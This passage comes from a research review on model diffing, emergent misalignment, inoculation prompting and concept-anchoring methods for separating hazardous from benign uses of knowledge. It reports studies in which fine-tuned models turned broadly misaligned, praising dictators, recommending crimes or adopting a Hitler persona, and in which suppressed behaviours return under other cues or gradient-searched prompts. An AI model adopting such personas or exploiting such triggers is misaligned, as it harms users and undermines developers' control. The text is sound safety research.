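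The theorem covers a much simpler case than a language model, with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and a single missing feature. It also requires far more dimensions than features, the opposite of superposition. But nobody has to name or label the new feature. Training supplies only the total y, and the feature emerges because the old ones can't account for all of it. An axis for acceptable use might emerge in the same way if the training targets depended on use. If topic alone predicted those targets, the model wouldn't need a new axis to fit them.

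### Comparing two models with one dictionary

In a large model nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers compare the versions before and after training directly, which they call model diffing. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared set of features. Let x and x′ be the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model. Then

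z = TopK(½(W_enc x + W′_enc x′)), x̂ = W_dec z, x̂′ = W′_dec z.

Each feature i has a single strength zᵢ but two directions, dᵢ in the original model and dᵢ′ in the fine-tuned one. To see whether it belongs to only one model, researchers compare their lengths:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖).

A ratio near 0.5 means both models share the feature. A ratio near 1 means only the original model has it, and a ratio near 0 means only the fine-tuned model does. If fine-tuning strengthens a direction, the ratio falls. If it rotates the direction by 90 degrees without changing its length, the ratio stays at 0.5, so detecting a rotation requires checking the angle between dᵢ and dᵢ′ as well. If training only moved a boundary in later layers, the crosscoder does not detect the change.

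Some features that seem to belong to only one model are artefacts. Shi and colleagues report that researchers traced part of this effect to the training objective. One cause is the sparsity penalty, which shrinks features as it does in an ordinary SAE. For example, if a feature is active at strength 1 and its true directions have lengths 0.2 in the original model and 0.6 in the fine-tuned one, the original model's share of the total length is 0.25. If the objective adds a penalty of 0.4 times each length to the squared error, the best lengths become 0 and 0.4. The original model's share falls to 0, so a feature that fine-tuning only strengthened looks new. Another artefact is decoupling, in which the dictionary uses different features for the same concept in the two models, so each feature can look exclusive to one model.

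TopK avoids the penalty, but it tends to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. Only a few features can be active at once, and common shared features reduce the reconstruction error most. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and add the loss

‖(x′ − x) − (W′_dec − W_dec) z_Δ‖²,

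where z_Δ contains only the strengths of the reserved features. Part of the training text consists of answers that each model wrote to general prompts, which makes the differences between the models more visible.

They tested this on ten models with known changes. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Two had learned false facts, one concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. In all ten, at least one of the three top-ranked features was related to the change and affected behaviour when used for steering, though the effect was weak for the cat preference. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models. The paper reports that two standard designs succeeded on four models each, but it lists five for one of them.

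To check for false discoveries, the team compared two identical copies of a model, and all the reserved features had ratios between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass because identical copies have no differences to misread. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test.

Steering the original model along the recovered misalignment direction made it misaligned too. Kassem and colleagues infer that the direction was already there but normally inactive. However, the same method made an original model endorse an implanted falsehood it normally rejects, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The two models' later layers are probably similar enough to respond similarly to an added vector, even one the original model never produces itself. Checking whether the original model's activations vary along the direction on ordinary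 text would be a better test of whether the axis existed before further training.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a case of entanglement under training, because training on one behaviour also changes others. Most of the effect disappeared when the examples presented the same code as material for a security course. Inoculation uses a similar change of framing. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a broader set of 48.

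Much of the evidence suggests that further training strengthens directions a model already has. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that emergent misalignment also arises under other conditions, including reinforcement learning. They compared SAE features before and after fine-tuning and found several that represent misaligned characters. One, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it. Training on a few hundred benign examples was enough to restore alignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) similarly found that, in four open models, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became stronger, while those for refusal and safety became weaker. The features that controlled misalignment responded to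 web texts about villains and domination.

Overlap between features could explain why the change spreads. Let v be the direction for the trained behaviour, such as careless advice, and u a direction for malice, both of length 1. Suppose a layer computes h = Wx, and a training step on input x strengthens v by adding ηvxᵀ to W, where η is the size of the step. On another input x′, the reading along u then changes by

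η (x · x′)(v · u).

The change spreads if the two inputs and the two directions both overlap, even if no training example contains malice. With v · u = 0.6, an update that raises careless advice by 2 on some input also raises malice by 1.2. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the overlap between inputs. Fine-tuning shifted activations in similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, and the shifts were more similar when the prompts' activations overlapped more. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted how aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards.

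Filtering the training data would test this explanation. If overlap with harmful features causes the spread, removing the examples closest to those features should reduce misalignment more than removing the same number at random. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable method, which projects training examples onto a persona vector before fine-tuning to flag those likely to induce the trait. But the flagged examples may also be the most harmful ones. To isolate the effect of overlap, the comparison should be with removing examples that human readers or another model judge equally harmful but that lie further from the persona vector.

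Two behaviours can be changed separately even when their directions overlap. In the example, moving an activation along v − 0.6u raises careless advice and leaves malice unchanged. But raising careless advice by 1 this way takes a movement of length 1.25, compared with 1 along v, so training that favours small changes would move the activation along v. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. Training with an added KL penalty can find a direction that causes only the narrow behaviour, but the general direction achieves a lower loss and is more robust to perturbations, so ordinary training favours it.

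Different kinds of harmful data also seem to change much the same parts of a model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that fine-tuning on different narrow tasks changes the weights in similar directions. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights associated with one harmful domain often reduced the emergent misalignment caused by later fine-tuning on another. Attention heads move information between tokens, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model it studied.

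Nadaf tested whether such a shared structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. He then used the differences in activation to find a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. These subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the shared subspace to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

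This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning used existing directions, but not that those directions carried only broad misalignment, because removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's code experiments also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley's team found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

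The overlap may come from pretraining text. David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, a group that studies AI alignment, suggest in *Thousand-dimensional structure* (2026) that models learn to group behaviours because they occur together in people. Someone who writes malicious code may well be malicious in other ways, and this correlation helps the model predict the next token. Next-token prediction does not train models to separate behaviours that developers want to keep apart.

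Strengthening an existing axis may not fully explain emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters, and compares how models answer questionnaires in various roles before and after training. If the internal directions for those characters also become more alike, training has merged axes as well as strengthened one. Measuring the angles between persona vectors before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish merging from strengthening, provided the comparison includes models fine-tuned on harmless data.

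## Training a model to tell acceptable from unacceptable uses

Emergent misalignment mostly disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the context in which a model learns a behaviour affects how far the behaviour spreads. In October 2025, two research teams turned this finding into a training method called inoculation prompting. Lee, Han and Yun later applied the method to hazardous biology. Their work is the most direct attempt so far to make a model refuse hazardous questions while still answering benign ones on the same subject.

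### A cue that absorbs the unwanted behaviour

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both on unrelated prompts. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. An instruction to use capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish. Spanish and capitals occurred together in every example, so separating them required the instruction, which worked because the model had already learned what it meant.

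Suppose the original model would use Spanish with probability 0.01 and capitals with probability 0.01, independently. The loss on a training example, counting only these two choices, is

−log 0.01 − log 0.01 ≈ 4.6 + 4.6.

If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 0.9, the loss becomes

−log 0.9 − log 0.01 ≈ 0.1 + 4.6.

Nearly all the remaining loss comes from capitals, so that is mostly what training changes. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a general version. For a request x and an answer y, let

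A(x, y) = log π(y | x, cue) − log π(y | x),

where π is the original model's probability. A is large for answers that the cue makes much more likely. Training under the cue lowers the implied reward for y by βA, where β is a constant, so the cue "explains away" the part of the reward that comes from the unwanted behaviour.

This account predicts that a cue works only if it brings out the behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, the other paper of that name, measured how strongly different instructions produced an unwanted behaviour before training and how well they then inoculated against it. The two measures had correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. In a fifth, the model did not follow the instructions, so the first measure could not predict which would work. Small changes in wording also mattered. Against sycophancy, "Behave as if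 the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

One of their experiments tested a problem much like confusing topic with hazard. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews on data where every review that mentioned ambiance was positive and every other review was neutral or negative, then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on ambiance. Adding an instruction that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions that named an irrelevant category did much worse. Like projecting out a known confound, this method requires someone to identify the confound first.

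Part of the effect arises because any fixed prompt can become a condition for whatever a model learns under it, as Riché and Warncke point out in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Removing the prompt then weakens wanted traits as well as unwanted ones. Varying the prompt's wording restores the wanted traits but also brings back some of the unwanted ones. The prompt's meaning also matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that prompts describing the trait did better than placebo prompts.

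A cue can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. A similar cue for capitals, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect. A symbol that starts with no meaning might also become a usable cue through such training.

### Token Inoculation, step by step

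In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues used such a symbol, a special token added to the model's vocabulary. They call it the inoculation token, and this report calls it the marker. The method has four steps.

The researchers first score sentences for hazard. They take biology papers that an existing benchmark associates with hazardous knowledge, and sort the sentences into two groups using one list of terms for laboratory manipulation and another of terms from clinical medicine and public health. They then convert 1,000 sentences from each group into vectors with a separate text-embedding model. The hazard axis is the average laboratory vector minus the average clinical vector, scaled to length 1, and a sentence's hazard score is the cosine between its vector and this axis.

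They then continue pretraining on 5,000 of the biology papers and 10,000 general documents. They put the marker directly before the 40.5% of biology sentences that score above 0.15. The model learns from the text as usual, but the training loss excludes the marker, so the model does not learn to write it. The score is crude, and the marked sentences in the paper's example include one about which immune cells control a very common virus.

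Fine-tuning then pairs hazardous questions with two different responses:

| Question | Marker before the response | Response in training | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Yes | The hazardous answer | 2,000 |
| Hazardous (500 of the same questions) | No | A refusal | 500 |
| General conversation, common sense, school science | No | An ordinary answer | 7,089 |

In the main version, the questions are multiple-choice, so a hazardous "answer" is only a letter. No row contains benign questions about virology, so whether the model answers them depends entirely on how it generalizes.

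Finally, the provider serves the model without the marker. The marker goes at the start of the model's response, where the provider's software can place it but a user can't. When Lee and colleagues placed it there, Qwen2.5-14B answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly and refused none, so it had kept the knowledge. Without the marker, the model refused 86.3% of the questions. It refused 88.8% when the marker was in the user's question instead. This protection assumes that users can't access the model's weights.

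### Against refusal training and unlearning

Lee and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives. Refusal training used the same data without the hazardous answers. Unlearning methods change the weights to remove the knowledge itself. The strongest of them, RMU, disrupts the activations for hazardous text while trying to preserve those for benign text. To summarize each result, let W be accuracy on hazardous questions and X accuracy on benign virology questions. Then

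safety = 1 − W/W₀, utility = X/X₀,

where W₀ and X₀ are the original model's accuracies. The summary score is the harmonic mean of safety and utility. For Token Inoculation, W fell from 79.2% to 17.9% and X from 53.6% to 48.2%, so safety was 0.77, utility was 0.90 and the score was 0.83. The table gives averages over three runs on Qwen2.5-14B. The benign column covers biology, virology and subjects outside science.

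| Method | Hazardous questions correct | Benign questions correct | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.51 |

Token Inoculation lost 5.5 points of benign accuracy, while refusal training lost 31.8. Token Inoculation also had the highest summary score on the four other models tested. But the size of its advantage is uncertain because refusal training was very unstable. Refusal training's summary score had a standard deviation of 0.35 over the three runs, and it averaged 0.64 on this model in another comparison in the same paper.

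The difference between 17.9% and 22.9% does not mean that RMU left more knowledge in place. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so RMU's model was answering at about chance, while Token Inoculation scored lower because refusals count as wrong answers. The two methods differ more clearly when the model has to write its answer, as it did in a second comparison with one run per method:

| Method | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: actionable detail | Benign virology: refused | Benign virology: correct |
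|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

"Actionable detail" is the share of responses that at least one of three judge models flagged as containing information someone could use to cause harm. RMU's model answered nearly every hazardous question, usually wrongly, but a wrong answer can still contain such information. The refusal-trained model produced less actionable detail than the Token Inoculation model, but it refused nearly half the benign questions. The Token Inoculation model still refused almost a third of them.

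To measure how well refusals distinguish the two kinds of question, Lee and colleagues define refusal selectivity as

1 − (refusal rate on benign questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions).

Selectivity is 0 if the model refuses hazardous and benign questions at the same rate and 1 if it refuses only hazardous ones. From the table, it is 1 − 30.1/87.9 = 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 1 − 48.2/94.7 = 0.49 for refusal training. RMU would score 1 even though it refused only 0.4% of the hazardous questions, because it refused none of the benign ones. The measure therefore means little unless the model refuses most hazardous questions.

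### Whether knowing the answers helps

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it can predict the answer a question calls for, because its refusal can then depend on that answer instead of on the general subject. To test this, they varied the share of the 2,000 hazardous answers that were correct from 30% to 100%, in five levels with five runs each, and kept all other training data the same. They estimated how much knowledge each model retained by counting the hazardous questions it answered correctly with the marker in place. Models that retained more were more selective without the marker, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

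This is better evidence than a comparison of different methods, because the researchers set the share of correct answers. But the 0.54 is a correlation with the accuracy they measured afterwards, not with the share they set. Some runs may have trained better than others, which could raise both accuracy and selectivity. In a smaller version with answers of several sentences, the correlation over 15 runs was 0.68 with measured accuracy and 0.52 with the assigned share, and the second figure is the cleaner estimate of the causal effect.

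The analysis also kept only runs that refused more than 10% of hazardous questions and less than 50% of benign ones. This rule excluded only one run, but it depends on the same refusal rates that determine selectivity. Besides withholding knowledge, the wrong answers train the model to give false answers under the marker, which may make training noisier in general. Replacing them with correct answers to harmless questions would help separate the two effects.

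### Whether a new dimension surfaced

The main axis of variation in activations runs from benign to hazardous questions in both the refusal-trained model and the inoculated one, although Token Inoculation might have brought out a dimension of acceptable use that no one had labelled in the benign questions. To see where refusals changed, Lee and colleagues recorded activations just before the response, at layer 45 of 48, and found the direction of greatest variance in each model. In both models, it nearly matched the direction from the average virology question to the average hazardous question, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.96. These cosines don't measure the angle between the two models' axes, because each compares two directions within one model.

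Of 166 benign virology questions, the refusal-trained model refused 97 and the inoculated model refused 33. In the refusal-trained model, the chance of refusal rose to 100% along the main axis, following the same pattern for benign and hazardous questions. At the far end of the axis, the inoculated model still refused hazardous questions up to 100% of the time, but it refused benign questions at the same positions only about a third of the time. Its refusals must therefore depend on other information besides position on the main axis.

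That information could already have been in the model since pretraining. Suppose two questions both have position 1.2 on the main axis, while a second direction gives 0.8 for the hazardous one and 0.1 for the benign one. A model that refuses whenever the main-axis position exceeds 1 will refuse both. If training changes the rule so that the model refuses whenever the sum of the two values exceeds 1.5, it will refuse only the hazardous one. Training has then rotated the boundary between answering and refusing, while the two directions have stayed the same.

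It could also represent something other than acceptable use, such as differences in writing style between the two sets of questions. The keyword score also partly defined the distinction beforehand, because it determined which sentences got the marker and which questions the model learned to refuse. The model may have learned a version of that score.

The paper also reports the marker's effect inside the model. At layer 45, adding the marker made words such as "Sorry" and "Cannot" less likely and "virus" more likely. When the researchers used the marker only in fine-tuning, and not in continued pretraining, it still suppressed "Cannot" but no longer promoted "virus", and hazardous accuracy fell only to 36.9%. Pretraining therefore seems to connect the marker to a subject, while fine-tuning makes it suppress refusal.

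A decisive experiment would start from matched questions that share a topic, style and keyword score but differ in use, none of them from the training data. Researchers would record activations at several layers in four versions of the model: the original, the one after continued pretraining, the refusal-trained one and the inoculated one. At each layer they would remove the component along the main axis v,

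r = h − (h · v)v,

and fit a direction w to the remaining difference between hazardous and benign questions on half of the topics. The test is whether w separates the questions on the other half.

If probes already work on the original model, training only strengthened an existing distinction or connected it to refusal. A new axis is likely only if probes fail on both the original and the refusal-trained model, across several layers and with plenty of examples, but one works after inoculation in repeated runs. Researchers would then need to show that the model uses the direction w when deciding whether to refuse. Removing w should make the inoculated model refuse the two kinds of question at the same rate again, without changing its accuracy in virology. If this requires removing several directions, the model has a subspace for acceptable use rather than a single axis.

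### When other cues bring the behaviour back

Conditioning leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, so it is safe only if nothing other than the cue triggers that behaviour. With ordinary inoculation prompts, other prompts often trigger it too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that came to identify as Hitler after fine-tuning. One inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. Without a prompt, the inoculated models never identified as Hitler and gave misaligned answers 2% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, they identified as Hitler 90% of the time, and some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13%.

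Whether a prompt brings back a trained behaviour may depend more on the activations it produces than on its words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared activations just before the response in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts that brought the behaviour back produced activations closer to those from inoculated training, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The result is a correlation for two behaviours, but it suggests that developers could search for harmless-looking prompts whose activations lie close to those the cue produces.

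A special token does not solve the problem by itself. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a "quarantine token" is present. They then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. But telling it in ordinary words that it was "in quarantine mode" raised the rate to 51%, removing the whole benefit. Plain inoculation prompting did better on harmful advice. Documents that linked the token to harmless behaviour, such as relating everything to baking, also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect did not depend on what the token meant.

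Token Inoculation is similar enough to need the same tests. Lee and colleagues checked what happens when a user types the marker, but a prompt that resembles the marked laboratory text would be a closer equivalent of "quarantine mode". A control that marks random sentences would also show how much the hazard score contributes.

One remedy is to use counterexamples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, assume that 5% of the training examples are clean in this way. Their stratified method puts the inoculation prompt only on the other 95%. It gives the clean examples a variety of other prompts, including negations of the inoculation prompt, and repeats them until they make up a quarter of training. In all six settings, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not request it, and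 on average it kept more of the wanted behaviour. Mistaking a mixed example for a clean one did much more damage than the reverse, so it is better to leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. For dual-use knowledge, the obvious clean examples are benign questions on the same subject, with answers, which Token Inoculation's biology training lacked.

Another remedy replaces the inoculation prompt with removable weights. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a small set of added weights to produce only the unwanted behaviour, freeze it, and attach it while a second set learns the task, then discard the first set. In one test, the training answers were French text in a cipher. Models trained this way learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French words. An inoculation prompt failed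 here because the original model could not use the cipher on request. In separate tests for unexpected triggers, the basic version of the method left far fewer of them than prompts did. But it kept less of the wanted behaviour on average across nine settings, though the confidence intervals were wide.

The last remedy is a cue that users can't type. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) teach a frozen model a new word for the unwanted behaviour, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. They use the word as the cue in fine-tuning, then delete it from the vocabulary. In one test, they fine-tuned Qwen on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the English inoculation prompt was typed in, 32% of answers were misaligned after the stratified method, compared with 0.1% after training with the new word. Putting the word back restored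 the behaviour, so the method had only hidden it.

Africa and Holmes also tested about 1,040 typed prompts, and none produced activations close to the word's. The word's learned meaning was essential, because when they used a token with a random vector instead, typing the single letter "z" brought the behaviour back in Qwen. The method did poorly on sycophancy and harassment, where the behaviour appeared without any cue. An attacker with the weights could also partly defeat it on two of three models by using gradients to search for prompts. Gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from harmful examples to weights that developers later delete, usually leaked less of the unwanted behaviour. On Gemma, though, it kept the wanted trait in only 13% of sports answers, compared with 89% for the learned word.

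### Scoring unlearning by use

Kale and Harris used their ConceptGuard pairs to test whether unlearning can remove the harmful use of a concept while keeping the benign one. They first fine-tuned each model on both kinds of answer, then applied an unlearning method to the harmful ones. A model's contextual separation is its helpfulness minus its harmfulness, judged on new questions based on those answers.

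The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with harmfulness and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
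| Original trained on benign answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Original trained on benign answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the harmful answers less likely, removed the harmful behaviour but left the model less helpful than before. The other three methods preserved more of the model's helpfulness on benign uses, but also more of the harmful behaviour. RMU did best, with half the separation of a model that had never trained on the harmful answers. Results may be better with larger models, since RMU's separation rose from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter version.

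The last row may not contradict the claim that a model must learn hazardous answers to refuse them precisely, because the original Llama already had safety training and a harmfulness of only 0.08. The benign examples mainly had to make it more helpful. The test questions also closely follow the training answers, including the benign ones, whereas Token Inoculation had to generalize to benign virology questions without training on any. Kale and Harris did not test conditioning on a cue. Testing it with their pairs would be a fairer comparison, although they left out the most dangerous subjects.

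Separation gives the same score to a model with a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harmfulness of 0.4 as to one with 0.4 and 0, although the first is dangerous and the second merely unhelpful. Averaging over concepts also hides large differences between them. On the smallest Qwen model, all four unlearning methods separated benign from harmful use well for anonymity and badly for robotics and surveillance. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the methods on that model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. If these methods acted on one general axis of acceptable use, the results would probably be more even across concepts.

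## Fixing an axis in place during training

The methods so far search for a concept after training has determined where it lies. Even Token Inoculation does not specify where the model represents the distinction. The alternative is to choose a direction beforehand and train the network to represent the concept along it. The labels then determine the axis, as in the identifiability results, so no search is needed afterwards.

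### Pulling red to a chosen point

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) tests this on colours, using small autoencoders that compress the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour into four or five numbers, then rebuild the colour from those. The researchers decided in advance that the first number would stand for red.

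The network scales each representation z to length 1,

ẑ = z / ‖z‖,

so only its direction carries information. Training then minimizes the reconstruction error plus several penalties. The separation penalty is the average, over all pairs of colours in a training batch, of

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰.

A pair with a cosine of 0.99 adds 0.37 to the penalty, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.00003, so the penalty pushes near-duplicates apart and has almost no effect on other pairs.

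The attraction penalty applies only to colours with the label "red":

1 − ẑ · v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

The penalty is 0 when the colour lies at the chosen point, 1 at right angles to it and 2 at the opposite point. For a concept that needs more than one direction, a similar penalty sums the squares of all coordinates outside a chosen subspace. In some runs, this second penalty kept vivid colours in the first two coordinates, where they formed a colour wheel.

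The repulsion penalties apply to every colour, with or without a label:

ẑ₁² + max(0, −ẑ · v).

The first term pushes colours off the red axis, and the second pushes them away from its far end. The colours that aren't red don't need labels, but the first term also pushes red off its own axis. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this through timing. They made repulsion strong early on to clear the axis, then reduced it to near zero by halfway through training. Attraction took over from about step 200 of 1,500. They found no fixed penalty weights that worked well in any experiment, so they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the representations move.

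Each run drew 96,064 colour samples and labelled about 83 of them (0.09%) red. The labels were noisy: pure red was labelled only 8% of the time, and other reddish colours less often. But the samples came from a grid of 512 colours, so each colour came up about 188 times and pure red alone would have received about 15 labels. This made the supervision less sparse than it seems from the percentage.

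### Why deleting red also damaged cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski removed red in two ways. Suppression acts while the network runs, subtracting the red component from any representation that points towards v. Deletion permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate, and the network rescales what remains to length 1. The table shows how much each method raised the mean squared error, with and without repulsion during training.

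| Colour | Attraction only: suppressed | Attraction only: deleted | With repulsion: suppressed | With repulsion: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If suppression turns red into medium grey, the expected error is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.25. If deletion turns it into a random colour, the expected error is ⅓. The measured errors are close to these predictions.

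Cyan is the opposite of red, with full green and blue and no red. With attraction alone, nothing kept cyan off the red axis, and it settled near the negative end, around (−1, 0, 0, 0). Suppression doesn't affect that end, but deletion removes the whole coordinate. Cyan is then left with three numbers close to zero, and rescaling them to length 1 turns tiny accidental differences into an arbitrary direction. The same happened in a model without the colour wheel, where deletion raised cyan's error by 0.25.

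Repulsion cleared both ends of the axis, and deletion then left cyan intact. This version used five coordinates instead of four, probably to leave enough for representing the other colours. Directions in four dimensions have three degrees of freedom, the same number as colours, so reserving one coordinate for red would have left too few.

The table shows the best models from 60 runs per experiment, which the researchers chose partly for how selectively the intervention affected red. They measured selectivity as the R² between each colour's error and its similarity to red. Over all 60 runs, R² averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression but 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for deletion. Red reached its intended place in every run, so clean deletion is harder to achieve than correct placement.

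### Named concepts as a compulsory step

A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, goes further and makes every prediction pass through named concepts:

x → c → y.

The network first predicts a value for each concept in c from the input x, then predicts the answer y from those values alone. One loss compares the predicted concepts with their labels, and another compares the predicted answer with the correct one. The original method needs labels for every concept on every training example, whereas anchoring needs a few labels for a few concepts.

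Named values can carry information that their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to decide which virology questions to refuse, and its only concept is "about viruses". The correct value is 1 for every question, so it can't distinguish hazardous questions from benign ones. But the model can predict 0.90 for benign questions and 0.99 for hazardous ones, with little effect on the concept loss, and refuse those above 0.95. The axis labelled "about viruses" then separates benign from hazardous questions, a distinction that nobody defined and the label doesn't indicate.

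*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y),

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If half the questions in the example are hazardous, the true concept reveals 0 bits about the right decision and the predicted one reveals 1 bit.

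One test for leakage is to retrain the model with the concept labels shuffled among the examples. Shuffled labels carry no information about the answer, so a model that still predicts it well must be getting the information some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other, and found strong leakage in a model whose last step takes continuous concept values as input, but no sign of it in the paper's own design. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that rounding such values to 0 or 1 weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

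A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for the standard bottleneck, but only because it predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a truly strict bottleneck may discard information that the task requires but the chosen concepts leave out.

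In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, has a softer bottleneck just before its output. It splits the activation into three parts:

h = (named concepts) + (unnamed concepts) + (remainder).

The output scores are a linear function of this sum, so each concept's direct contribution to a score can be calculated exactly. An automatic labeller marked where the more than 33,000 named concepts occur in over a trillion tokens of text. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. Another penalty discourages correlation between the named and unnamed parts, but it covers only linear dependence.

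The concept module makes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. That gap reflects both the module's effect and the difference in compute. In a more direct comparison of smaller models with and without the module, Madsen and colleagues found a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. However, their measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts includes unnamed concepts. If acceptable use isn't among the 33,000 named concepts, the model can still represent it in the unnamed part, where someone would have to search for it.

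Steerling-8B also has a version of the cyan problem. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because those words lay on the direction's negative side. Madsen and colleagues therefore lower only the scores of words on the positive side.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

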